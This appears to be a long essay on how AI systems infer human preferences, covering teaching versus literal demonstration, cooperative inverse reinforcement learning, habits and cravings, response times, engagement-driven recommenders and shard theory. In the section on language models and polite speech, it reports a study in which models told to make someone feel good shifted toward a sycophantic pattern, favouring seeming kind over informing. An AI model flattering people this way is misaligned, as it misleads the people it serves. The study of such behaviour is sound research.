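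Liu and colleagues suggest training one model to behave as people expect a sensible assistant to behave, and a separate one to simulate people with all their errors. They propose this for other reasons, but it might also help here. A developer could keep the simulator for research and give the assistant no direct access to it. The assistant would still need to find out what people want, and the safest way would be to learn from people who are trying to communicate their preferences to it.

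## Actions and words meant to teach

A smoker who wants an assistant's help can make sure it is watching and then drop a full packet in the bin, rather than leave it to infer everything from a month of smoking. Binning the packet gets rid of the cigarettes, but the smoker has also chosen to do it for what it reveals. Ho, Cushman and colleagues describe a demonstration as an ordinary act combined with a shared understanding that the actor also means to convey something. Because of that understanding, a pause or an exaggeration can carry a meaning it wouldn't have if the actor thought nobody was looking. An observer who reasons only about unwatched behaviour, as in inverse planning, misses this added meaning.

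### What a path over the lawn reveals

*Literal or Pedagogic Human?* (Milli and Dragan, 2019) gives an example with two paths to the same place, one over grass and one over pavement. An observer knows that the pavement is allowed and wants to learn whether the grass is too, starting with both answers equally likely. An actor who only wants to arrive avoids the grass if it is off limits, and takes either path equally often if it is allowed. The observer therefore learns that the grass is allowed if the actor walks on it, but can't be sure either way if the actor takes the pavement.

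A *literal* observer assumes that the actor is only trying to arrive. After seeing the actor take the pavement, it concludes

$$P(\text{off limits} \mid \text{pavement}) = \frac{1}{1 + 0.5} = 0.67$$

An actor who wants to teach would choose differently. In the model of teaching by Ho, Littman and colleagues (2016), in *Showing versus Doing*, the teacher prefers demonstrations that would lead a literal observer to the truth:

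$$P(\text{demonstration} \mid \text{truth}) \propto P_{\text{literal}}(\text{truth} \mid \text{demonstration})^{\alpha}$$

The number α sets how strongly the teacher favours the clearest demonstration. Suppose the grass is allowed and α is 1. The literal observer would assign probability 1 to the grass being allowed after seeing a walk on the grass, and 0.33 after seeing a walk on the pavement, so the teacher takes the grass with probability 1/(1 + 0.33) = 0.75. A *pedagogic* observer reasons that a teacher who could have shown that the grass was allowed would probably have done so. It therefore treats a walk on the pavement as stronger evidence that the grass is forbidden than the literal observer does.

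| Actor's aim | Chance of taking the pavement when grass is allowed | Credence that grass is off limits, after pavement |
|---|---|---|
| Only arriving | 0.50 | 0.67 |
| Teaching, α = 1 | 0.25 | 0.80 |
| Teaching, α = 2 | 0.10 | 0.91 |
| Teaching as clearly as possible | 0 | 1 |

The teacher could then take into account how the pedagogic observer reasons, and the observer could adjust in turn. With α at 1, one more round of this raises 0.80 to 0.86. In Patrick Shafto and colleagues' 2014 account of human teaching, teacher and learner adjust to each other in this way until neither has a reason to change.

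The same reasoning applies to teaching a concept. Someone who explains "even numbers" with the examples 2, 2 and 2 has said nothing false, but a learner would probably think they meant the number 2. The examples 2, 18 and 202 rule that out.

### How people change what they do

Ho and colleagues tested whether people demonstrate like this. In their first experiment, sixty people recruited online moved through a grid with three possible goals. Half earned a bonus for reaching the right goal. The other half, the demonstrators, earned a bonus that depended on a partner who would see their moves without knowing where the goal was. Arriving at a goal already reveals it, but demonstrators still tended to take routes that ruled out the other goals early. For two of the goals, they did so on an average of 1.82 trials out of 3, compared with 1.05 for the other group. The model predicted no difference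 for the third goal, but demonstrators swerved more often there too, perhaps to make their final approach look more deliberate.

The second experiment gave people more to teach, because orange, purple and cyan tiles could each be safe or carry a penalty of 2 points, which made eight possible reward functions. White tiles were always safe. People doing the task took efficient routes to the finish. People showing it wandered through several safe colours, stayed on coloured tiles when white ones were available, and went back and forth over the boundary between two safe colours. On average, they revisited tiles 1.38 times, compared with 0.10 times for people doing the task, and the two groups scored about the same number of points.

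A standard IRL algorithm, which has no model of teaching, recovered the true rewards better from people who were showing how to do the task than from people who were just doing it. Visiting every safe colour is informative even to an observer that doesn't know why the actor did so, although an observer that assumes efficiency might mistake this wandering for confusion.

### Whether infants recognise teaching

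A pedagogic observer first has to know that someone is teaching. In 2009, Gergely Csibra and György Gergely proposed that human infants are born prepared to recognize this, a theory they called *natural pedagogy*. On their account, infants take eye contact, their own name and the sing-song speech adults use with babies as signs that an adult is about to show them something. They then expect to learn something general, such as what this kind of object is for, rather than just something about that adult at that moment. In an experiment that Csibra and Atsushi Senju published in 2008, six-month-olds followed an adult's gaze to an object only if the adult had first looked at them or spoken to them in sing-song speech.

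Critics reply that such signals may simply get the infant's attention. In 2014, Joanna Szufnarowska and colleagues had an adult look down and shiver before turning towards an object. Six-month-olds followed the adult's gaze, even though shivering isn't a teaching signal. This is a good objection to the claim that infants follow gaze only when someone addresses them. It leaves open whether infants learn something different when someone addresses them, which matters more for preference learning. Older children do seem to learn differently when they are being taught. Ho and colleagues cite studies in which children imitated more, and formed more abstract ideas of what objects do, when an adult made it clear that they were teaching.

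### A game that gives people a reason to teach

Standard IRL assumes that the human acts as usual, without trying to teach. *Cooperative Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues, 2016) instead describes a game between a human and a robot. Both receive the human's reward, but only the human knows the reward function. The robot doesn't adopt the human's desires as its own, so learning that someone wants coffee in the morning won't make it want coffee. The robot has to learn the reward function to be able to help, and the human has a reason to teach it because a better-informed robot is more useful.

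They prove that an expert demonstration isn't always the best one, using a game about office supplies. A paperclip is worth θ to the human and a staple 1 − θ. The human first makes two items in any combination. The robot then makes either 90 of one kind or 50 of each. Suppose θ is 0.49, so the human likes staples very slightly better. An expert who thought only about the present would make two staples, for a reward of 1.02. A robot that expected this kind of expert would infer a clear preference for staples and make 90 of them, worth 45.9. If the human makes one of each, they get 1.00, and the robot makes 50 of each, worth 50. The human gives up 0.02 to gain 4.1. In general, making one of each is better if

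$$\underbrace{90\theta - 40}_{\text{gain from the robot}} \;\geq\; \underbrace{1 - 2\theta}_{\text{loss now}}$$

which holds for θ above 41/92, or about 0.45, when the human prefers staples. By symmetry, the upper limit is about 0.55.

Hadfield-Menell and colleagues also simulated a robot learning to navigate a map. An expert went straight to the best spot and stayed there, so the robot learned little about the other spots. A simulated teacher visited other good spots too. Across 500 reward functions per condition, the robot did better on every measure after learning from the teacher. But the optimal solution to this kind of teaching game assumes that the two players have agreed on their strategies beforehand, and a person and a new household robot have not done so.

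*Pragmatic-Pedagogic Value Alignment* (Fisac, Gates and colleagues, 2017) replaces this agreement with a model of teaching from cognitive science. The human is noisily rational and chooses actions partly for how the robot will interpret them, and the robot takes this into account when interpreting them. In one of the paper's kitchen scenes, the robot expects salad, but the human wants soup and waits instead of chopping spinach. A literal robot learns too little from the wait to stop expecting salad. A *pragmatic* robot, the paper's term for a pedagogic observer, infers that someone who wanted salad would have chopped spinach on that turn to show it.

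With four possible recipes and a fairly reliable human (β = 5), the human and robot cooked the right meal 97 per cent of the time, compared with 46 per cent under standard IRL. With a very erratic human (β = 1), the figures were 29 and 24 per cent. All the humans were simulations that behaved as the robot expected, so the experiment measures how much mutual understanding helps once it exists. There may also be more than one way to understand each other. If pressing a blue button could mean "fetch the blue object" or "fetch the red one", either convention works as long as both players follow it. Malik, Palaniappan and colleagues (2018), in *An Efficient, Generalized Bellman Update For Cooperative Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, greatly reduced the computation needed to solve such games and found that teaching also emerged in larger ones.

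### Telling instead of showing

People mostly explain what they want in words, and the lawn argument applies to words too. If Alice says she ate some of the cookies, Bob concludes that she didn't eat them all, because otherwise she would have said "all". The *Rational Speech Acts* framework models this with a literal listener, a speaker who chooses words with that listener in mind, and a pragmatic listener who infers what the speaker meant from that choice.

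Sumers, Hawkins and colleagues (2022), in *How to talk so AI will learn*, apply it to rewards. Their speaker is guiding someone who picks mushrooms, and can give an *instruction* ("take the spotted red one") or a *description* ("blue ones are bad"). Which is better depends on the horizon H, the number of choices the listener will make before hearing anything else:

$$U = \frac{1}{H}\, U_{\text{present}} + \left(1 - \frac{1}{H}\right) U_{\text{future}}$$

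Suppose the instruction is worth 2 points in this patch but only 0.2 in an average later one, where the spotted red mushroom may not grow, and the description is worth 1 point everywhere. If H is 1, the instruction is better, with 2 points to the description's 1. If H is 5, the description is better, because the instruction averages only 0.56 points per patch. In their simulations too, instructions were better for a closely supervised listener and descriptions for one that had to act alone. Similarly, an assistant told only to "hide the cigarettes on my desk" wouldn't know what to do about cigarettes at a party.

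Sumers and colleagues then tested their models on people. The speaker model predicted what people said, and a pragmatic listener recovered the rewards they had in mind. Adding this listener to ordinary trial-and-error learning sped it up and reduced losses along the way. When the listener didn't know how far ahead the speaker was thinking, inferring this together with the rewards made it less likely to make mistakes.

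*Show or Tell?* reports a teaching game in which teacher and learner didn't always perceive the same things. The mismatch harmed teaching by language more than teaching by demonstration. For example, "blue mushrooms are bad" is little use to a learner who sees those mushrooms as purple. Demonstrations were less likely to convey nuance, however.

### Why the literal observer can be safer

So far, an observer that expects to be taught looks better than one that doesn't. Milli and Dragan asked what happens when the observer is wrong about whether it is being taught. In the lawn example, we can measure the observer's error as the average squared difference between its credence that the grass is allowed and the truth (1 if it is allowed, 0 if not). Here the teacher always gives the clearest demonstration.

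| | Actor is teaching | Actor is only arriving |
|---|---|---|
| Pedagogic observer | 0 | 0.25 |
| Literal observer | 0.06 | 0.17 |

A literal observer learns a little less than it could from watching a teacher. A pedagogic observer assumes that actions are meant to teach, so when it sees someone walking along the pavement with no intention of teaching, it becomes certain that the grass is off limits, even though half of the people who don't mind walking on the grass also take the pavement.

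Milli and Dragan prove that this ordering holds in every game where both players have the same payoff. Write H₀ and H₁ for the literal and teaching human, R₀ and R₁ for the literal and pedagogic robot, and U for the payoff. Then

$$U(H_1, R_1) \geq U(H_1, R_0) \geq U(H_0, R_0) \geq U(H_0, R_1)$$

The first step holds because R₁ is by definition the best response to H₁, and the last because R₀ is the best response to H₀. The middle step assumes only that someone who tries to teach a literal robot does at least as well as someone who doesn't try.

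By this proof, a robot should still be pedagogic when people are known to be teaching. But when Milli and Dragan ran both robots on the demonstrations from the coloured-tile experiment, the literal robot inferred the right reward function more often, even from people who were trying to teach. That difference was small enough to be chance, but the pedagogic robot clearly failed with people who weren't teaching.

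The researchers suggest that not everyone who is told to teach does so. The teaching model described only 70 per cent of the people better than the literal model did. When the researchers simulated such a mixed group, the pedagogic robot's accuracy fell to 90 per cent and the literal robot's hardly changed. This explains only part of the result, since the pedagogic robot would still have been ahead at 90 per cent. Real teachers must also depart from the model in ways nobody has identified, and these departures affect the pedagogic robot more because it infers more from each step.

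A blend of the two models predicted the teachers' moves far better than either alone, but a robot that used the blend inferred rewards no better. Milli and Dragan prove that one model can predict behaviour better than another yet lead to worse inferences about its causes. Their example depends partly on a prior that gives the wrong frequencies, because an error in the less predictive model happens to cancel the error in the prior. Shah and colleagues' grid experiments showed that the general point holds without this example.

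Lazarski and Fernández Fisac (2026), in *Corrigible Assistance in One Round*, defend the pragmatic robot on different grounds. A human and a robot take turns adding blocks to a stack. Shape A needs two more blocks at the side, and shape B needs one at the side and one on top. The human wants A, but the robot gives A a probability of only 0.2. If the human puts a block at the side, a literal robot raises this to at most

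$$\frac{2 \times 0.2}{1 + 0.2} = 0.33$$

and finishes shape B. If the human puts the block on top, the robot also finishes shape B. Nothing the human does can stop it. A pragmatic robot reasons that someone who wanted B would have put the block on top, which fits B alone, so it takes the side block as a signal for A and builds the right shape. Lazarski and Fernández Fisac argue that such a robot gives people more control whether or not its model of them is accurate.

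I think this is right about people who know the signal. But someone who wants shape B and isn't trying to signal anything may well start with the side block, and the pragmatic robot will then spoil their shape. The paper proves its results for games in which signalling carries no penalty, and it had no human participants, so we can't tell from it how many users would learn the convention.

### Language models and polite speech

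Chatbots both interpret what users say and choose what to say back, and they seem better at interpreting. *How Hypocritical Is Your LLM judge?* (2026) compared how well language models judge whether a remark suits its context with how well they produce such remarks, and many models were substantially more accurate as judges. *On the Same Wavelength?* (2025) also found language models weak as pragmatic speakers. A developer therefore can't assume that a model that understands users' hints will ask questions that users understand.

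Politeness complicates matters for any listener who wants the truth, as with the formal relative who has just given someone an iPhone. A friend who thinks your cake deserves one star out of five may call it "not amazing". Erica Yoon and colleagues modelled this in 2020 with a speaker who weighs three aims:

$$U = \omega_{\text{inf}}\, U_{\text{inf}} + \omega_{\text{soc}}\, U_{\text{soc}} + \omega_{\text{pre}}\, U_{\text{pre}}$$

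The speaker wants to inform the listener, make them feel good, and come across as a certain kind of person. The number φ describes that person, from purely kind at 0 to purely informative at 1.

In *Cognitive Models Can Reveal Interpretable Value Trade-offs in Language Models*, Murthy, Zhao and colleagues (2025) gave models from Anthropic, Google and OpenAI the same kind of scene, with eight possible remarks to choose from, and worked out which weights best explained the choices. Letting a model reason briefly before it answered raised φ by about 0.23, and more reasoning made no further difference. Instructions to be informative or kind moved the models in the expected direction, but much further than they moved people, whose φ was 0.49 when told to be informative and 0.37 when told to be kind.

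When told to make someone feel good, the models shifted towards a pattern that Murthy and colleagues had proposed as a sign of sycophancy. The models put a high weight on appearing kind and low weights on informing the listener and actually making them feel better. The instruction asked for something close to flattery, so a harder test would use a model that had learned to flatter without being asked. Murthy and colleagues suggest this as a next step.

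They also tracked two smaller open models, Qwen and Llama, during training on human or synthetic preferences. The weights changed most in the first quarter of training, and the choice of starting model seemed to matter more than the choice of feedback data or training method. The commercial models they tested have since been replaced, so the method will probably stay useful longer than the specific results.

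Like any form of preference inference, this method depends on an assumed planner. The weights describe what a language model values only if the model chooses its words roughly as Yoon's speaker does. A model might pick "not amazing" because reviewers often write that about bad cakes, and the method would still infer some concern for the baker's feelings.

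## Several valuation systems in one brain

Yoon's polite speaker weighs three aims before choosing a remark, but people do many things with much less thought. A smoker might light a cigarette over coffee because they have decided this is a bad week to quit, because the smell of the coffee sets off a craving, or because they have reached for the packet while reading the news every morning for ten years. Psychologists attribute these three cases to different systems for controlling action, and each system can put a different value on the same cigarette.

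### Plans, habits and reflexes

*Goal-directed* control selects an action based on its expected result and how much the person values that result now. A *habit* is an action that a familiar situation triggers without this evaluation. *Pavlovian* control consists of inborn reactions, such as approaching food or pulling away from pain, that new cues can come to trigger. *Active Inference, homeostatic regulation and adaptive behavioural control* gives the example of an animal that salivates at a bell because food has often followed it. A craving at the smell of coffee may work similarly.

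There are three corresponding types of algorithm, as *Goal-directed, habitual and Pavlovian prosocial behavior* explains. A *model-based* planner predicts results from its knowledge of the environment. A *model-free* learner only keeps a record of how well each action has turned out. A pre-programmed system has a fixed response to each situation. In its simplest form, the model-free learner updates its record Q after each reward r by

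$$Q \leftarrow Q + \alpha\,(r - Q)$$

where α sets how fast it learns. The term in brackets is the *reward prediction error*, the difference between the reward it got and the one it expected.

*Speed/Accuracy Trade-Off between the Habitual and the Goal-Directed Processes* describes how experimenters can tell a habit from a goal-directed action by making the reward unattractive. After a rat has learned to press a lever for food, they make the food repulsive by pairing it with illness, then give the rat the lever again. No food arrives during this test, so the rat can't learn from it that pressing leads to something nasty. A rat with little training presses less, which requires knowing what the lever used to deliver. A rat with extensive training keeps pressing. If its stored value for the lever is 10 and the learning rate α is 0.1, the first unrewarded press lowers the value only to 9.

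An observer who saw only the lever presses would conclude that the well-trained rat still likes the food. According to *Cognitive Control of Eating*, people who are trying to avoid snacks reach for cookies for much the same reason that the rat keeps pressing the lever.

### Detecting both in one person

The two-step task, which Centaur's critics used, can detect planning and habit in the same person without making anything repulsive. In *Model-based influences on humans’ choices and striatal prediction errors*, Daw, Gershman and colleagues (2011) gave 17 people about 200 rounds of the task. In each round, people chose between two options, A and B. Option A led to a red screen 70 per cent of the time and a blue one otherwise, and B did the reverse. On either screen they chose again and might win money. The chances of winning changed slowly, so people had to keep learning.

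Suppose someone picks A, lands on the blue screen by chance and wins. A model-free learner then values A more. A planner raises the value of B more than that of A, because B leads to the blue screen more often. If the win adds 10 to the value of the blue screen, the planner adds 7 to the value of B and 3 to the value of A.

| What happened after choosing A | Effect of habit on choosing A again | Effect of planning on choosing A again |
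|---|---|---|
| Usual screen, win | More likely | More likely |
| Usual screen, no win | Less likely | Less likely |
| Unusual screen, win | More likely | Less likely |
| Unusual screen, no win | Less likely | More likely |

The participants' choices showed both patterns. Daw and colleagues fitted a model that adds the two kinds of value, and the median participant gave 39 per cent of the weight to planning and 61 per cent to model-free learning. This mixed model fitted better overall than either kind of learning alone, though people varied a good deal.

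The weight is an unreliable measure of how well someone can plan. *When Does Model-Based Control Pay Off?* found in simulations that planning doesn't earn more money in the original two-step task, so people have little reason to plan. *Disentangling the Component Processes in Complex Planning Impairments Following Ventromedial Prefrontal Lesions* found that neither patients with brain injuries nor healthy participants showed any sign of planning in the two-step task. In a board game, though, patients with damage to the ventromedial prefrontal cortex did not look as far ahead.

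*Goal-directed behavior and hippocampal activity predict real-life impact of drinking intentions* found no detectable relation, among people with alcohol use disorder, between how severe the disorder was and how much they relied on planning in this task. Addiction may therefore involve something other than habit taking over, and the same may be true of a smoker who reaches for a cigarette.

### Wanting something without liking it

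Until the late 1980s, most neuroscientists believed that the brain chemical dopamine produced the pleasure of rewards. Kent Berridge recalls in *Evolving Concepts of Emotion and Motivation* that he believed it too, until his experiments on rats changed his mind.

Those experiments needed a measure of pleasure that didn't depend on how hard a rat would work for food, so Berridge and his colleagues put a taste directly into the rat's mouth and watched its face. Most other tests, including counting how much an animal eats, require it to approach the food first. *Lateral hypothalamus, nucleus accumbens, and ventral pallidum roles in eating and hunger* points out that such tests therefore mix the pleasure of eating with the motivation to get food. Nearly all the data that preference learning uses also mixes pleasure with motivation.

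When researchers raised dopamine, rats ran more eagerly towards sweet food, ate more of it and worked harder for it. Blocking dopamine had the opposite effects. But neither change reliably altered the rats' facial reactions to the taste, according to the review *Reconceptualizing anhedonia*. Berridge concluded that dopamine drives *wanting*, the pull towards a reward, and that *liking*, the pleasure of getting it, depends on other processes. This wanting also differs from a considered wish. Someone who wishes to quit smoking can still badly want a cigarette, in Berridge's sense, and hardly enjoy it.

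The idea that dopamine drives wanting rather than pleasure became the basis of a theory of addiction. Repeated drug use can make the dopamine system more sensitive. If dopamine drives wanting, the drug and its cues then attract people more strongly, while the pleasure stays the same or fades. *The Incentive-Sensitization Theory of Addiction 30 Years On* argues that if dopamine caused pleasure, people with an addiction would enjoy the drug more and need less of it, which nobody thinks is how addiction works.

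Edmund Rolls thinks that a single process sets the goal for both wanting and liking. In *Emotion, Motivation, Reasoning, and How Their Brain Systems Are Related*, he argues that evolution would be wasteful if genes had to specify separately what an animal works for and what it enjoys. He attributes the apparent split to conditioned approach, the Pavlovian pull of a cue. This is a reasonable objection to separating wanting from liking throughout life, but it makes little difference in the smoker's case, because Rolls accepts that dopamine controls conditioned approach and that conditioned approach contributes to addiction.

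A rat's facial expressions are also behaviour, and someone has to decide that licking the lips expresses pleasure. That decision seems safe, but it is still a normative assumption in Armstrong and Mindermann's sense.

### A reward function that fits nobody

If several systems influence one choice, a single reward function fitted to that choice may match none of them. Suppose that the smoker's planning puts a cigarette 5 points below abstaining, while habit puts it 4 points above. With the median weights from the two-step task, the combined advantage of smoking is

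$$0.39 \times (-5) + 0.61 \times 4 = 0.49$$

A noisily rational actor with β = 1 would then smoke on 62 per cent of occasions. Standard inverse reinforcement learning would infer that the smoker slightly prefers smoking, which is true of neither system. It would also predict badly when the weights change. If the smoker has a quiet day and planning gets 70 per cent of the weight, the combined value falls to −2.3 and the chance of smoking to 9 per cent. Standard inverse reinforcement learning would have to attribute this to a change in what the smoker wants, although both systems value cigarettes as they did before.

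An observer could model the two systems separately, but it would then have to decide which of them to help.

### Which system speaks for the person

Kleinberg, Mullainathan and Raghavan (2022), in *The Challenge of Understanding What Users Want*, divide a person into an impulsive system 1 and a forward-looking system 2, and define the person's actual preferences as those of system 2. Kleinberg and Mullainathan (2023), in *The Inversion Problem*, similarly define preferences as what people would choose if they chose more deliberately. They add that nobody can hope to measure true preferences, "whatever that may even mean".

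Two arguments support favoring the reflective system. First, a habit reflects how things turned out in the past, so it can outlast the reasons for it. A smoker's stored value for a cigarette comes from having enjoyed thousands of them and doesn't account for an illness twenty years away. Second, the reflective system can make room for the impulsive one. Kleinberg and Mullainathan describe someone who can't resist Doritos and so keeps only a few small bags at home. The small bags let this person enjoy some Doritos without eating too many, which impulse alone would not have achieved. An automatic pantry that learns from what they eat then undoes this limit by replacing the small bags with large ones.

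But Kleinberg and Mullainathan acknowledge that automatic responses can beat deliberate ones, sometimes by a lot, when a situation is predictable and people have had practice. A cook who reaches for the salt without thinking may know more about their own taste than they could explain. Deliberation also gives people time to consider what they ought to want or how they will look to others. Someone who plans every meal for its health benefits may leave out pleasures they would miss.

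The argument about outdated habits supports reflection only where circumstances have changed or the consequences come late. Both conditions hold for smoking, and neither holds for salt. So there is a good case for siding with the smoker's wish to quit, but it depends on facts about cigarettes and on the smoker's own view, and it doesn't show that the reflective system is the real person.

### What hesitation reveals

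Choices alone can't separate a preference from an error, but the process behind a choice provides other evidence, and the easiest to observe is how long the choice took. *A rational model of people’s inferences about others’ preferences* (Gates, Callaway and colleagues, 2021) gives the example of a friend who immediately chooses a film over a hike, but takes a long time to choose a film over a museum. She picked the film both times, but you would guess that she likes museums more than hiking.

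Their explanation uses the *drift diffusion model*, in which the mind collects noisy evidence x for one option over the other until the total reaches a threshold:

$$dx = \beta\,(u_a - u_b)\,dt + \sigma\,dW$$

Here u is how much the person values each option, β is how sensitive they are to the difference, and σ dW is random noise. The person chooses option a if x rises to θ and option b if it falls to −θ, so a larger θ means a more careful person. The resulting choice probabilities follow the formula for noisy rationality exactly. The model adds a prediction about time, as this example with β = 1, σ = 1 and θ = 2 shows:

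| Difference in value | Chance of choosing the better option | Average time |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.88 | 3.0 seconds |
| 2 | 0.9997 | 1.0 second |
| 4 | Almost 1 | 0.5 seconds |

Someone with a difference of 2 and someone with a difference of 4 would make the same choice nearly every time. An observer could therefore watch what they chose for years without learning whose preference was stronger, but could tell within a few choices by timing how long each person took to decide.

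Gates and colleagues inverted this model with Bayes' rule and compared it with people's judgments. As the model predicts, participants inferred a stronger preference when someone chose quickly. They could also predict the person's choice between two options the person had never compared, like the museum and the hike. When they knew the person was being cautious or careless, they took that into account.

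People use this information less well than they could, however. In *Humans can infer social preferences from decision speed alone* by Bavard, Stuchlý and colleagues (2024), 46 observers watched other people divide points between themselves and someone else, and estimated how selfish each person was. These are the correlations between the observers' final estimates and the actual preferences:

| What the observers saw | Correlation |
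|---|---|
| Neither choices nor times | 0.13 |
| Times only | 0.41 |
| Choices only | 0.84 |
| Choices and times | 0.84 |

The response times contained much more information about preferences than the observers inferred from them. When the researchers fitted a drift diffusion model to the response times alone, the inferred preferences had a correlation of 0.83 with those inferred from choices. An AI system with the right model of how a person decides could therefore learn more from hesitation than people do.

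A quick choice doesn't necessarily come from the impulsive system. *Rethinking fast and slow based on a critique of reaction-time reverse inference* examined the idea that people are quick when they follow intuition and slow when they reason. After accounting for how strongly people preferred one option, it found no difference in speed between selfish and generous choices, or between patient and impatient ones. If the smoker lights up at once, that suggests a strong preference, which could have come from a craving or a firm decision.

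### Looking for beliefs and values in the brain

A more ambitious approach is to infer what an animal believes and then look for those beliefs in its brain. Wu (2018), in *Inverse Rational Control*, assumes that an animal acts sensibly given its own understanding of a task, which may be wrong. Suppose a rat returns every five minutes to a box that refills with food every ten minutes on average. The rat may think that the box refills faster than it does, or it may not mind the walk. The method searches for the assumptions and rewards φ that make the rat's actions most probable:

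$$\hat{\varphi} = \arg\max_{\varphi}\ P(\text{actions} \mid \text{what the animal observed},\ \varphi)$$

Wu tested this on a suboptimal simulated forager and recovered its internal model and reward function. *Inverse Rational Control with Partially Observable Continuous Nonlinear Dynamics* (2020) deals with tasks in which quantities such as position vary continuously.

The fitted model also gives a running estimate of what the rat believes, for example that the box is 80 per cent likely to be full. Neuroscientists can check whether any recorded brain activity rises and falls with that estimate. If two explanations fit the rat's movements equally well but imply different beliefs from minute to minute, the recordings could provide evidence for one over the other.

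Daw and colleagues scanned people doing the two-step task and measured activity in the *ventral striatum*, a region deep in the brain that receives dopamine. The activity reflected both habit and planning values, and it reflected planning more in people whose choices did too. The standard theory had been that this activity reflects only the prediction errors of a model-free learner. The result counts against a separate habit system with its own signal in that region. An observer therefore couldn't get separate habit and planning values from a scan of the ventral striatum.

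Better recordings would help with some of this, but they wouldn't settle which values the assistant should serve. A planner and its negated twin can have the same internal quantities with the signs reversed, so activity that tracks "how good this is" in one tracks "how bad this is" in the other. Evidence such as facial reactions would count against the twin if we assume that those reactions express pleasure. Even if scientists found and correctly labelled every valuation signal in the smoker's brain, they would only have described the conflict between a craving and a wish to quit, and the assistant would still need a reason to side with one of them.

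### When an app serves the wrong system

Recommender systems face this problem on a huge scale, because they learn what people want largely from their clicks and viewing. Kleinberg and colleagues compare them to a party host who refills a bowl of crisps after a guest empties it, while the guest is hoping that someone will take the bowl away.

In their model, a user looks at a series of posts. Each post is worth v on average to system 2 while its interest lasts, and after each one there is a probability q that it lasts. Time spent elsewhere would be worth W per post. Once system 2 has had enough, posts are worth nothing to it, but each post still has a probability p of drawing system 1 on to the next. Kleinberg and colleagues call p the *moreishness* of the content. If the user opens the app at all, the expected benefit S and the expected number of posts T are

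$$S = \frac{v - W}{1 - q} - \frac{pW}{1 - p} \qquad\qquad T = \frac{1}{1 - q} + \frac{p}{1 - p}$$

System 2 foresees all this and stays away if S would be negative. With v = 3, W = 1 and q = 0.8, making the content more moreish has these effects:

| Moreishness p | Posts viewed | Benefit to the user |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 5 | 10 |
| 0.5 | 6 | 9 |
| 0.8 | 9 | 6 |
| 0.9 | 14 | 1 |
| 0.92 | 0 | 0 (the user quits) |

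A company that measured only the number of posts would see steady improvement until the user deleted the app. It could also have reached 14 posts with no moreishness, by finding content that held system 2's interest for longer, and the benefit would then have been 28. Session length doesn't distinguish these cases. The company in this model wants only to make its users happy, so better intentions wouldn't solve the problem.

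The model treats only system 2's preferences as the person's own, so it gives no weight to what system 1 enjoys. Kleinberg and colleagues also allow for content that is both more moreish and more valuable to system 2, in which case some moreishness can leave the user better off.

A study of real users found a conflict of this kind, but mostly over politics. Milli, Carroll and colleagues (2023), in *Engagement, User Satisfaction, and the Amplification of Divisive Content on Social Media*, collected tweets from the timelines of 806 Twitter users. They compared the ten tweets that Twitter's algorithm ranked highest with the ten most recent from accounts the user followed, and asked users whether they wanted to see tweets like each one. Users liked the algorithm's choices slightly better overall, by 0.06 of a standard deviation, but liked its political tweets less, by 0.18. The algorithm also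 favoured tweets whose authors were angry, by 0.47. In Twitter's own earlier experiments, people spent more time on the site with the algorithm than without it.

Milli and colleagues then ranked the same tweets, about twenty per user, by what users said they wanted. The resulting timelines were less angry and less partisan, mainly because they contained fewer tweets from the user's political opponents and less hostility towards the user's own side. Hostility towards the other side stayed about the same.

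Kleinberg and Mullainathan describe an audit of Facebook that found nearly the reverse for race and religion. The feed ranked friends' posts lower when the friends belonged to another group, although users said they valued those posts just as much. The reflective answers were therefore less biased than the clicks on Facebook, but may have been more one-sided than the clicks on Twitter. Milli and colleagues suggest that people favour their own political side deliberately. They also caution that users had only about twenty tweets to choose from, half of them picked for engagement, and might have welcomed more civil tweets from opponents.

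Kleinberg and Mullainathan suggest that companies ask a small sample of people what they value and learn which behaviour predicts the answers. Reading an article to the end or commenting on it is probably more deliberate than clicking on it, so a large gap between these measures could show where clicks are misleading. But even comments are partly automatic. If bias towards one's own group falls by half between clicks and comments, the data don't show how much would remain in a fully deliberate choice. Researchers would need a mathematical theory of automatic behaviour to estimate that, and most psychological theories predict only the direction of such effects, not their size.

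Milli and colleagues also tried another ranking based on what users said they wanted. When a user rated several tweets equally, it ranked those less hostile towards political opponents higher. This greatly reduced hostile content without showing people more of their own side. The users hadn't asked for that rule, which came from the researchers' own view of what a good timeline contains.

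## How inborn drives become learned values

Suppose the smoker wants to quit because they fear dying young or don't want to worry a friend. A newborn can have neither wish, because it has no idea of death or of that friend. Yet most people come to care about both kinds of thing. If evolution had a part in this, it acted through genes, which have much of their effect before a person has learned anything.

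Alex Turner, an AI alignment researcher, argued in 2022 against the most obvious explanation of the fear of death, in which genes build a circuit that detects thoughts of death and responds with fear. Such a circuit would have to connect to the neurons that represent death, but people learn that concept, and nothing determines in advance which neurons will represent it. By the same argument, genes couldn't build a circuit that reacts to the thought of cheating on a partner or of somebody's higher status. But signals from the eyes arrive by the same route in nearly everyone, so genes could build a circuit that detects something like a baby's face in those signals and triggers a reward.

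Genes influence the whole adult brain, including whichever neurons come to represent death. Similarly, a training procedure and its data determine everything in a trained neural network, but the engineers who chose them don't know where in the network a given concept will be. So someone who wanted an AI system to value trees couldn't write a rule, before training, that counts the trees in the system's model of the world.

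Turner argues against the idea that each concept ends up in roughly the same place in everyone's brain. In people blind from birth, brain areas take on very different functions. A circuit wired to the place where sighted people have the concept of a person would miss it in blind people, though they care about others too. He put the chance that genes reach several such thoughts directly at about 3 per cent, after earlier estimates of 4 and then 8.

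Imprinting suggests a way round the problem. A newly hatched gosling reacts to large moving things nearby, and learns what its mother looks like from whatever sets off that reaction. This usually works, though a gosling that sees a person first may follow the person. Genes don't need to specify the finished concept if they can direct learning toward roughly the right thing at the right time. They can also use signals from inside the body. Animals had ways of regulating food intake and temperature long before they had a cortex, so a newer, learning brain could get some of its goals from feelings such as hunger. But in both cases the inborn signal is fairly crude, and the animal has to learn the rest.

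### Shard theory

Turner and Quintin Pope call their account of that learning *shard theory*. A shard is a learned motive that becomes active in particular situations. A person's values are a collection of shards, all of which grew out of simple inborn rewards.

Suppose a toddler hears her grandmother's voice, goes towards it and gets a biscuit. An inborn circuit rewards the sweet taste, and the reward strengthens whatever thoughts and movements came just before it. After enough biscuits, the voice alone makes the child want to go to her grandmother. The motive is now attached to a learned concept that her genes did not have to specify. Unlike a habit, the motive can also guide planning, so years later she may work out which train to take for a visit. Motives can conflict, as when coffee with friends triggers a smoker's liking for cigarettes and a cough at night triggers the fear of illness.

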